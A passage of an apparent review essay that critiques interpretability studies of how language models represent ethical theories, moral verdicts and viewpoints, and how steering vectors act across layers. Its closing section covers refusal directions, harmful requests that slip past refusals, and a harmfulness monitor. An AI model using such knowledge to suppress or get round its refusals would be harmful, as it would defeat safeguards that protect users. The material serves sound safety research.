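Moral theories are most readable at a late layer in Llama and an early one in Qwen, but 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen have a KL within 0.005 of the best. That is a small difference: moving just a third of one point from deontology to utilitarianism in the equal guess for the singer lowers the KL by 0.005. Llama's probe error varies far more than this between reasoning steps, from 0.103 at the third to 0.138 at the second.

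Llama's 26 near-tied layers make up almost a third of the network, and they span more of it if they aren't all adjacent. A different random split of the scenarios could easily move the peak to another of them, so layer 63 is better understood as one of many layers that work about equally well. The best layer also changed with the random seed in OLMo-3 7B, but there accuracy was close to its ceiling. Here the probes are far from perfect and the curve is still flat, so a harder task doesn't necessarily produce a sharper peak.

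The probes at 23 of Qwen's layers failed, which leaves 58 layers in the comparison. A failed probe is only weak evidence that a layer lacks the information, especially when neighbouring layers have it, since the residual stream carries information forward. The probes may have failed because Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate at every layer, and a rate that suits small activations can be unstable on large ones. Rescaling each layer's vectors before fitting the probes would test this explanation.

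They also tried each model's probes on the other model. The KL was 0.182 in both directions, worse than the baseline, even after they searched all 81 layers for the best match. They take this as evidence that the representations are mostly specific to each model. But the test would almost certainly have failed even if the two models organised ethical theories identically. Both models use vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a probe from one will run on the other, but nothing in training makes the 500th number in Llama correspond to the 500th in Qwen.

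### The layer sweep edits stored vectors

For steering, Huang and colleagues built a vector from answers in which utilitarianism was the dominant theory. They averaged the activations over answers that kept the same dominant theory throughout and subtracted the average over answers that drifted. They call the result the utilitarian direction, although both groups of answers are utilitarian and the vector is the difference between consistent answers and ones that drifted.

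They computed this vector once per model, at the best reading layer, and tested it at 14 other layers. At each one, they added the vector at a strength of 0.3 to the stored activations of 30 answers, applied that layer's probe to the edited activations, and measured how much the predicted drift changed.

| Layers tested | Reduction in drift, Llama | Reduction in drift, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, 16 (average) | 0.8% | 3.1% |
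| 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 (average) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 (average) | −1.3% (more drift) | no consistent effect |
| Largest at a single layer | 6.7% (layers 6 and 30) | 8.9% (layer 1) |

These are the numbers that seem to put the best steering layers near the input. But the model never processes the edited activations. No later layer receives them and no text comes out. The probe's equation shows how little the sweep can reveal:

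softmax(W(h + αv) + b) = softmax(Wh + b + αWv)

The last term, αWv, consists of five numbers that are the same for every step of every answer. Adding the vector is therefore exactly equivalent to changing the probe's constants b and leaving the activations alone. Suppose the probe gives these shares to the two leading theories in a four-step answer:

| Step | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism | Dominant | Utilitarianism × 1.15 | Dominant after the edit |
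|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | virtue | 0.276 | utilitarianism |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | virtue | 0.265 | utilitarianism |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 | utilitarianism | 0.334 | utilitarianism |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.25 | virtue | 0.288 | utilitarianism |

If the edit raises the utilitarian score by 0.14 at every step, it multiplies that share by about 1.15 relative to the others. Rescaling the shares to add up to 1 would not change their order. The dominant theory changed at two of the three transitions before the edit and at none after it, so drift drops to zero even though the reasoning text is the same. Any vector that happened to favour one theory in a layer's probe would have this effect, so random vectors would be a useful comparison.

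Differences in activation size may also favour the early layers. If Llama's and Qwen's activations grow with depth, as OLMo's do, early probes need larger weights W to produce the same range of scores as later probes. A vector of fixed size then shifts the early scores more.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits in the current version of the paper. They write that the sweep measures how well one direction transfers across layers and does not identify the layer where an intervention designed for that layer would work best. They note that the 6.7% reduction reflects a change in two reasoning steps, and they treat only the order of the three groups of layers as a finding. They also call the estimates an upper bound on what real steering could achieve, which seems too strong because later layers can amplify an edit as well as dampen it.

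Dampening did occur, however, in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a model's ratings of a story's emotions change as it reads. An edit at one layer showed up clearly on that layer's probe, but it faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged. The edit would have looked successful in a sweep on stored activations.

### Steering while the model writes

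In the other test, Huang and colleagues ran each model and added the vector to its residual stream as it wrote its answers, at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. They used 500 scenarios per model, split by whether the original answer had kept one dominant theory (212 for Llama and 196 for Qwen) or drifted. They then compared the accuracy of the final judgments in the two groups.

| Model | Strength | Accuracy, consistent group | Accuracy, drifting group | Gap (points) |
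|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 62.3% | 61.0% | +1.3 |
| Llama | 4 | 63.0% | 67.1% | −4.1 |
| Llama | 10 | 64.7% | 64.9% | −0.2 |
| Qwen | 0 | 54.6% | 51.8% | +2.8 |
| Qwen | 4 | 64.8% | 61.3% | +3.5 |
| Qwen | 5 | 62.2% | 58.3% | +4.0 |

At the strengths the paper highlights, 10 for Llama and 5 for Qwen, steering widened Qwen's gap from +2.8 to +4.0 points but lowered Llama's from +1.3 to −0.2. These figures compare the same scenarios with and without steering. An earlier version of the paper made Llama's −0.2 look like an improvement because its unsteered comparison included only drifting answers that changed theory at every transition, which made the starting gap −2.1.

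Neither change is convincing, because with groups of this size each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so none of the six gaps is clearly different from zero. The gap is also an odd measure of steering, since it doesn't show whether the model reasoned in a more utilitarian way or drifted less. Less drift may not be an improvement either. When Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models to use a single theory throughout the four steps, accuracy fell by about 7 points.

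The larger change in the table is Qwen's accuracy, which rose by about 10 points in both groups at strength 4. Steering may have caused this, but Huang and colleagues also stored the models' weights at 4-bit precision in all the steered runs, to fit them into memory, and used the original precision in the unsteered runs. Reducing precision in this way, called *quantization*, can change a model's answers by itself, and by very different amounts in different models. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested the same 4-bit format on a benchmark with very long inputs. Accuracy fell by 59% in Llama-3.1 70B and rose by 0.6% in Qwen-2.5 72B. Moral scenarios are short, so the effect on them is probably much smaller, but the gaps at issue are only a few points. An unsteered run at 4-bit precision would have shown how much of the change came from quantization.

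The accuracy score may be sensitive to how Qwen words its answers. Without steering, Qwen scored 49.9% on Moral Stories, about the same as guessing (50%), while all six OpenAI models in a pilot study scored 100%. A 72-billion-parameter model can surely tell that installing cameras to protect one's children is better than installing an electric fence. Some of Qwen's errors may come from how the researchers extracted or matched its answers. If so, steering could raise accuracy just by changing how Qwen phrases its verdict.

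### What this says about reading and steering layers

The mix of theories is somewhat readable by probes across a broad range of layers, especially in Llama. The study does not establish whether the best layer for reading is also the best for steering. The generation test used only one layer per model, so it offers no comparison between layers. The sweep covered many layers but did not steer the model, and it skipped layers 63 and 17. The two tests also can't be combined, because one used a strength of 0.3 and measured predicted drift, while the other used strengths of 4 to 10 and measured accuracy. The best reading and steering layers may well differ in these models, and there are general reasons to expect that, but these results are not evidence for it.

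The missing experiment is a layer sweep that measures steering in generated text. At every fourth layer, for example, a researcher would build a new vector from that layer's own activations and add it while the model writes, using the same relative strengths at each layer. Unsteered runs and runs with random vectors would use the same numerical precision. A scorer not told which layer was steered would then judge the share of each theory in the new text. With 20 layers, three strengths and 75 scenarios, this takes 4,500 answers per vector, which requires a lot of compute for a 70-billion-parameter model but is feasible. *Where Paths Split* uses separate directions for each layer to steer between utilitarian and deontological reasoning, but it selects its layers beforehand.

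The closest study to such a sweep used smaller models. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built Kantian and utilitarian vectors for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steered at layer 20 of 32, and scored every written answer from 0 to 1 for each theory. They then repeated the test at layers 12 and 26, with vectors built at those layers.

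Xu and Sun's main finding is that the Kantian and utilitarian vectors have almost the same effect. Telling a model to reason as a Kantian raised its Kantian score and lowered its utilitarian score, and telling it to reason as a utilitarian did the opposite. The changes in the two scores differed by between 0.75 and 1. With vectors at layer 20, both scores moved together, and the difference stayed below 0.083, which Xu and Sun had set as the smallest useful effect. In some cases the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers.

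The reason lies in how they built the vectors, by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply one theory. Most of that difference reflects being asked to apply any ethical theory at all. Splitting each vector into a shared part s and a specific part d gives

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

and d accounts for only 5–8% of the squared length. The method itself can work, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, pushed the text in opposite directions.

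Changing the layer hardly helped. At layers 12 and 26, the vectors still fell short of a useful difference in two of the models. In the third, one setting reached it, but only through the Kantian vector and with about a tenth of the effect of a written instruction. The surrounding layers did not reach it. At every layer, the part the vectors shared was at least six times as large, by squared length, as the part specific to each theory. A sweep that scored only utilitarian reasoning could therefore show a clear best layer for steering towards utilitarianism when that layer was only the best one for making the model talk like a moral philosopher. Ruling that out would require testing a vector for a rival theory at each layer too.

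## Moral verdicts, styles of reasoning and ethical viewpoints

Xu and Sun tried to steer towards one ethical theory but mostly steered towards ethical theory in general. Such mix-ups are easy because a moral text contains several things that a vector or probe could pick up. For example, in "Tom promised to visit his grandmother and went to the beach instead," the topic is a broken promise and the verdict is probably that Tom did wrong. The style of reasoning is how someone reaches that verdict, perhaps by applying the rule that people should keep promises or by considering the grandmother's lonely afternoon. A viewpoint is a position that a speaker holds, such as "I think a promise only binds you if keeping it does some good."

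A probe can distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones by detecting the topic alone. Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. The dilemmas had no verdict labels, so this result can't show whether the model represents a settled judgment, although Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it represents moral tension instead.

### Crossing the style of a question with its verdict

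Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, built a dataset that separates style of reasoning from verdict. Each item is a short scenario with a question about whether the action is acceptable. Rule-framed questions typically begin "Given the social rule that", followed by a norm, and consequence-framed questions typically begin "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The two styles and two possible verdicts combine to give four groups, each with 180 training examples.

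The balance matters because style and verdict could easily be correlated. If 90% of the rule-framed questions had the answer "unacceptable" and 90% of the consequence-framed ones had the answer "acceptable", a probe that detected only the verdict would identify the style correctly 90% of the time. In Shi's training set, the same probe would be correct 50% of the time.

Shi fitted one probe for style and one for verdict at each layer of three instruction-tuned models, using activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how strongly each probe's scores correlate with the two labels and with each other at the best layer.

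| Model | Best layer (relative depth) | Style scores and style | Style scores and verdict | Verdict scores and verdict | Style scores and verdict scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 (0.36) | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 (0.34) | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 (0.47) | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

This is good evidence against a single axis running from permissive to strict. Because the two labels are uncorrelated, one score's squared correlations with them can sum to at most 1, so an axis that tracked both equally could correlate at most 0.71 with each. The last column adds less evidence, because two scores that closely follow uncorrelated labels have to be nearly uncorrelated themselves.

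In Mistral and Llama, the correlations for both directions stayed above 0.85 at almost every layer, and Shi concludes that the directions are readable throughout the network. In Qwen, at least, the correlations were measured on the same 720 examples used to train the probes. With 3,584 numbers per vector, a linear probe can separate 720 examples under almost any labelling, so a high correlation on the training data is weak evidence about any particular layer.

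The probes also did well on new examples. At layer 10 of Qwen, both classified all 240 test questions correctly. The verdict probe's perfect score looks suspicious, since the model's own answers were right only 61.3% of the time. The model may represent correct verdicts that it doesn't give in its answers, but it seems more likely that the probe picked up a cue in the wording. Shi reports word-count classifiers, which could help check for such a cue, only for style and not for the verdict.

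Wording alone is clearly enough to tell the styles apart, because a word-count classifier also scored 100%. On 32 new hand-written questions, the style probe got 19 right (59.4%), which random guessing would match or beat about 19% of the time, while a simple keyword list got 24 right. When Shi trained the probe on three of the four data sources and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy was between 90% and 100% for three sources and 51.7% for the source whose questions begin "Given that" in both styles.

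The style direction therefore seems to depend heavily on how a question opens. Shi writes that the model has distinguished two ways of being asked rather than adopted a moral theory. For prompts with neither framing, position along the direction had no detectable correlation with the style of reasoning the model then used.

### Reading and steering in the same band of layers

Shi chose the reading layer with the Fisher ratio, which is the squared gap between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of their variances:

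J = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

For style in Qwen, J peaked at 5.58 at layer 10 and fell below 1 by layer 15. If both groups have the same spread, their separation fell from about 3.3 standard deviations to less than 1.4.

Shi steered by adding the style direction from layer 10 at each layer from 6 to 15 (relative depths of 0.21 to 0.54), and measured the change in the log-odds of an "acceptable" answer over an "unacceptable" one. At all ten layers, this change differed between rule-framed and consequence-framed questions. Among questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the difference was between 1.9 and 2.9.

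This is evidence against a general rule that concepts are readable at one depth and steerable at another. Someone who chose layer 10 because reading worked best there, without running a sweep, would have got about 70% of the largest steering effect. The best layers for reading in the other two models fall in the same range of depths, although Shi reports the layer sweep only for Qwen.

Part of the agreement comes from the study's design. Shi tested steering only at layers 6 to 15, because style was most readable around there, so the other 18 layers might steer just as well or better. Yu and colleagues list layer 3, which is outside this range, as the steering layer for the same model. Within the range, style was most readable at layer 10, but that layer ranked eighth of the ten for steering, and layer 13 ranked first. Readability peaks sharply, while steering works about equally well across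 many of these layers, so the best layer for reading is a safe but not optimal place to steer.

Two of Shi's tables also conflict. In the main test, steering at layer 10 moved the model's responses to rule-framed questions with the answer "acceptable" by 2.0 towards that answer. In the layer sweep, the same layer and strength moved them by 1.1 in the opposite direction. The sweep is therefore better as evidence that the vector has an effect at every layer than as evidence of what that effect is.

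At a slightly lower strength, the vector moved answers by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for two random vectors, so its effect didn't come only from disturbing the model. But deleting both directions at layer 10 changed almost nothing, so the model's verdicts don't depend on them at that layer.

Shi also wrote ten scenarios where the rule and the consequences support opposite verdicts. In one, a doctor with a single dose must choose between a child and an older patient who was first in line. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four out of ten to seven and changed no answers to the consequence-framed ones. Shi takes this as evidence that steering does not push answers towards "acceptable" in general. However, only three answers changed, and the model may have been more confident about the consequence-framed questions.

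*Where Paths Split* tries to change the style of the model's answer, rather than the style of the question as in Shi's experiment. It looks for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning rely on some of the same attention heads but on different MLP units, and blocks the signal from the shared heads to the units of the unwanted theory. This made models argue more often from the wanted theory. But the method picks MLP units that point towards the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology" in the output vocabulary, and the main scores depend on which of those words the model uses. Some of the measured success may therefore be a change in vocabulary, although the paper also reports supportive human ratings.

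### How a sympathetic account reaches the verdict

Konrad and colleagues traced moral information through the layers to a yes-or-no verdict. They took 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote three versions of each, one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract. They then asked the model whether the actions were justified and scored its answer as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A logit is the raw number a model gives a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

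In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B, the sympathetic text scored 12.18 higher than the condemning text on average. In the base version the difference was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Yet a probe could tell the sympathetic and condemning versions apart with at least 85% accuracy at every layer of both models. Its accuracy was highest at layer 14 of 34 in the tuned model (97%) and layer 25 in the base model (92%). Such high accuracy from the first layer suggests that differences in vocabulary explain much of the probe's success, and the paper gives no word-count baseline.

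To see where the framing affects the answer, the researchers compared the direction of the average difference between the sympathetic and condemning versions with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No" at the output. They did this at each layer. In the tuned model, the two directions' cosine similarity stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 (relative depth 0.74) and then fell. In the base model, it never went much above 0.05.

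A low similarity doesn't mean that the framing has no influence yet, because later layers can convert one direction into another. Konrad and colleagues checked this by copying the last token's vector at layer 20 from one version's run into another's and measuring how much of the gap between the two scores this recovered:

R = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

Copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic run gave an R of 0.885. For a typical pair, with a condemning score of −12 and a sympathetic score of 0, that would move the sympathetic score to about −10.6. Copying in the other direction gave an R of 0.521. Most of what decides the answer is therefore already at the last token by layer 20, although the framing direction and the "Yes" direction are still almost perpendicular there.

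A deletion test shows the conversion more directly. The researchers found the four directions along which the sympathetic and condemning versions differed most, deleted them at one layer and measured how much the 12.18-point gap shrank. They repeated the test deleting only the "Yes"/"No" direction, and then deleting only the parts of the four framing directions that don't overlap with it.

| Layer (relative depth) | Four framing directions | Framing without its "Yes"/"No" part | "Yes"/"No" direction alone | Best of 20 random deletions |
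|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.59) | 76% | 82% | 20% | 23% |
| 25 (0.74) | 99% | 82% | 65% | 5% |
| 28 (0.82) | 94% | 52% | 81% | 29% |

At layer 20, deleting the "Yes"/"No" direction has no more effect than deleting a random direction, so the framing must affect the answer in some other form. By layer 28, most of the framing's effect runs through the "Yes"/"No" direction. The framing directions come from the same 100 events as the test, which probably inflates their percentages, but that doesn't explain why the "Yes"/"No" direction becomes more important with depth.

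Attention heads in layers 23 to 25 seem to do much of the conversion. Replacing the outputs of ten of these heads with their average values removed 59% of the gap, while doing the same to ten random heads had no clear effect. The pathway also seems fairly specific to moral content, because for positive and negative descriptions of things like food and music, the similarity to the "Yes" direction at layer 25 was only 0.02.

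The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model uses the framing, not whether it represents it. The tuned model's result supports the second half of this conclusion, since the framing clearly affects its answer. The base model's result is harder to interpret because base models are trained to continue text, and they report no test of whether this one answers other yes-or-no questions sensibly. If it doesn't, tuning may have taught it to answer questions in general, including moral ones.

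The paired versions also differ in more than tone. For one mass killing, the sympathetic text is the killer's own justification and the condemning text is the account of a boy who died. In 17 of the 100 events, the sympathetic version made the tuned model less favourable, and in 15 of those the narrator was a wrongdoer. The model's verdict can therefore be the opposite of the speaker's viewpoint, so a probe for one may predict the other poorly.

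Konrad and colleagues' probe was most accurate at layer 14, well before the layers where the framing merges with the answer. Steering there might work well, since later layers could carry an added vector forward to the verdict, but the researchers didn't steer with the framing direction or report causal tests at that layer.

### Five kinds of moral question in six models

The verdicts in these experiments all concern whether an action is acceptable or justified. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used five kinds of question, one from each part of the ETHICS benchmark. The deontology questions ask whether something should happen given an excuse, the utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is preferable, and the virtue questions ask whether a behaviour reflects a trait. The other two parts cover justice and everyday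 moral acceptability.

The researchers trained a probe for each part at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. These probes predict the correct answer to a question, not which theory the model is applying. Huang and colleagues' probes do detect which mixture of theories a model is applying, in models about as large as the largest of these six.

In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was generally highest in the final third of the layers, reaching 95% for virtue but only 84% for utilitarianism. Deontology was an exception, peaking at layer 30 of 80. In the models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy levelled off around layers 18 to 22, roughly two-thirds of the way through. These verdicts are most readable in later layers than Shi's, but the two sets of verdicts come from different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

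Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other kinds of question. If models had a single direction for good and bad, a probe trained on one kind should work on the others. At 65% depth in Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue questions, but the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice questions, which is about chance. The probes' confidence stayed high when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that models represent different ethical frameworks in partly separate ways.

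This conclusion depends on the probes responding to ethical content, and later checks by Xu and colleagues cast doubt on that. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their original predictions. A probe that relies on the wording of one set of questions will fail on another set even if the model uses the same moral direction for both. Xu and colleagues still consider the transfer pattern robust as a description, but it is weak evidence that the model itself separates the frameworks.

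The paper reports that transfer between frameworks peaks at 65% depth in every model, but its plots compare only four depths (1%, 25%, 65% and 94%), so the true peak could be well to either side. For Gemma-3-4B, the paper also gives the 65% point as layer 16, even though that is less than halfway through the model's 34 layers.

In one test, disagreement between probes did go along with a change in behaviour. At 90% depth, Xu and colleagues applied both the deontology probe and the utilitarianism probe to each scenario and computed a conflict score:

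C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probes' predicted probabilities, and c measures confidence. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 give confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and a conflict score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researchers then had the model answer each scenario ten times. Scenarios with more conflict produced less consistent answers, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. But the difficulty of a scenario could easily cause both the conflict and the inconsistency, and the researchers had not yet controlled for it.

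They suggest intervening at 60–70% depth, where the frameworks are distinct but not yet too specialised. Their preliminary steering test gives little support for this. Adding the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. Since every prompt offers these two letters, the probes may partly detect which letter the model is about to choose. That would also help explain why the probes work so well near the output.

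### Viewpoints in the first person

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) studies short first-person statements that express a speaker's beliefs. A language model wrote the statements for 14 personas. Five hold ethical positions: virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism (roughly, the view that nothing is really right or wrong). The other nine have political views or personality traits. For each persona, the researchers compared 300 statements it would agree with to 300 it would not.

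The researchers took the last token's vector at every layer of three instruction-tuned models, each with 32 layers, and reduced the vectors to the few dimensions along which they varied most. The two groups were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31, counting from 0. They conclude that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the network.

The evidence for "only" is weaker, because it rests mainly on raw distance, which grows with the residual stream. These are the detailed results for the five personality personas in Llama-3-8B:

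| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between group centres | 0.37–0.41 | 27.2–27.6 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50–0.64 | 0.79–0.81 |

The distance grows about seventyfold. The silhouette score doesn't depend on scale. For each statement it compares a, the average distance to its own group, with b, the average distance to the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 0.5 means a statement is twice as far from the other group as from its own, and 0.8 means five times as far. The groups separate more clearly towards the output, but they are already well apart at layer 1, probably because of their wording. A probe might well have classified the statements accurately much earlier than layer 20.

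The comparison also covers only agreement and disagreement with a single position. To compare positions with each other, Cintas and colleagues searched Llama's last layer for the coordinates that best identified each persona's statements. About 17.6% of all coordinates were selected for all five ethical positions, compared with 9.4% for the four political personas and 7.6% for the personality traits. At most 1.4% were unique to any one ethical position. So utilitarianism and moral nihilism overlap heavily by this measure, even in the layer where agreement with each is clearest.

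Two ethical positions can share coordinates and still be distinguishable, because their values on those coordinates can differ. When the researchers searched for statements of one position mixed with those of the other four, 96% of the statements they picked out as moral nihilism were correctly identified, but only 44% for deontology.

A viewpoint may become clear in later layers than a moral topic, because the model has to combine what a statement is about with whether the speaker accepts or rejects it, and it may need the whole sentence for that. Late layers mostly serve to predict the next word, and a viewpoint affects what the speaker is likely to say next, so it may stand out there for the same reason as the moral content of Yu's Reddit posts. A verdict, like a decision to refuse a request, also has to shape the next words, which may be why Konrad and colleagues saw framing merge with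 the answer at a similar depth. But nobody has compared topics and viewpoints in the same model with the same measure.

Late layers may not be the best place to change viewpoints, even if viewpoints are clearest there. Cintas and colleagues did no steering, so they did not test this. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of steering a 32-layer model towards a persona's answer to a question about phenomenal consciousness. Steering at layers 14 to 16 raised the probability of that answer from 25% to 85% in one model and from 2% to 56% in another. In the first model, steering at layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered it to 7%. Each example is a single question on a different subject, but together they are a reason to test the middle layers before assuming that viewpoints should be steered in the late ones.

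A better test of viewpoints would keep the topic fixed and change who holds the view. "I think only consequences matter, and my brother thinks I'm wrong" and "My brother thinks only consequences matter, and I think he's wrong" use almost the same words, but only the first speaker is a consequentialist. A probe for the topic should give similar outputs for both sentences, while a probe for the speaker's viewpoint should give different ones. Running both probes at every layer, and then steering with both directions, would show whether viewpoints appear in later layers and whether steering them also works best there.

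## Harmful requests: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model that declines a dangerous request appears both to recognise that the request is harmful and to decide not to help. But a model may refuse a harmless request, such as translating a violent sentence for a novelist, or answer a harmful one. Early studies mostly measured recognition and refusal together, because they compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered.

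Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector H to the model's internal state and the decision to refuse adds a vector R. The differences between group averages are then:

refused harmful − answered harmless = H + R

refused harmless − answered harmless = R

answered harmful − answered harmless = H

The usual comparison, shown in the first line, can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. To separate them, researchers need cases where the model made a mistake.

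### A direction that produces refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the usual comparison in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer, and at each of the fixed markers between the request and the reply, they subtracted the average activation over 128 harmless requests from the average over 128 harmful ones. They then tested these vectors on other requests and, for each model, kept the one that best controlled refusals with little other change in behaviour. They therefore chose the layer by how well it worked for steering, rather than by how well harmful requests could be told from harmless ones there.

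Adding the vector at that layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model start a refusal, which it then completed with a typical excuse. We can't tell which from this result, because the vector mixes harmfulness with refusal.

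Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found several directions that independently influence refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals.

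### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just after it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. They compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last marker before the reply. The model can use the whole request at both positions, so the later one has no extra information about what the user wants.

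In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they computed the centre of the refused harmful requests and the centre of the answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to:

s = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

At the last token of the request, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the last marker, they grouped by how the model responded. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, averaging the results over the middle layers, and only the last token of the request tracked harmfulness in every model. The main contrast is therefore between token positions, and the average doesn't show whether harmfulness becomes readable at an earlier layer than refusal.

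The reversal might instead mean that the model changes its assessment between the two positions and misjudges exactly those requests that it handles wrongly. To address this, the researchers designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". These are the typical results for a harmless request, such as how to make a cake:

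| Vector added | Response to the request | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction, from the last token of the request | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction, from the last marker | Refuses | "No" |

The harmfulness direction passes a demanding test here. It leads to a refusal in one case and an affirmative answer in the other, so it can't simply be promoting words of refusal. The result for the refusal direction is less convincing, because "No" is the correct answer for a cake but also a negative word that the direction might promote anyway. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers confirmed that the test's "refusal rate" is just the rate of "No" answers. Neutral answer options such as A and B would show more clearly whether the model's judgment had stayed the same.

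Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, which makes them nearly perpendicular. But Wollschläger and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions can still affect each other once later layers process them.

To detect harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies each request by the cluster it falls into. It was 75% accurate on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Because refusals can be suppressed, a monitor that detects harmfulness directly is a useful second safeguard.

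### Early recognition, with or without safety training

Some studies find that harmful requests can be recognised in a model's early layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers on the last token's representation at every layer of base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance on the input embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more. With three classes (normal, openly malicious and disguised malicious requests), the linear classifier passed 95% by the sixth layer of every chat model, a relative depth of at most 0.19.

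Classifiers told malicious requests from normal ones about as well in base models as in chat models, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. But the malicious requests came from existing safety datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the writing style. Maruyama and Pace could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in an untrained OLMo, so high accuracy in a base model does not by itself show that the model has learned anything about ethics.

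Zhou and colleagues take the chance-level result on the embeddings as evidence that their classifiers weren't overfitting. But every prompt in chat format ends with the same marker, so no classifier could have beaten chance on the marker's embedding. An untrained network would have been a better control.

They examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which words score highest. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the highest-scoring words at layers 16 to 24 of 32 (relative depths 0.50 to 0.75) had a positive tone for normal requests and a negative tone for malicious ones. In the base version, the highest-scoring words at the same layers were formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request. Safety training thus seems to change what the middle layers do with a distinction that was already readable,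 much as Konrad and colleagues found for sympathetic and condemning accounts.

The researchers also measured how consistently each of seven chat models favoured the same five words across malicious requests. The more consistent models answered fewer harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.52 for openly malicious requests and −0.81 for disguised ones. With only seven models, the first correlation could easily be due to chance.

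### Where safe and unsafe text separate best

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, give a detailed account of safe and unsafe text in four small language models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters. They also tested four encoder models, which process a whole text at once and are not designed to continue it. At each layer they looked for the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the scatter within each class. They used 500 examples to find the directions and another 100 to choose a layer. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers:

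| Relative depth | Education policy | Social media | Implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| First layer | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Last layer | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

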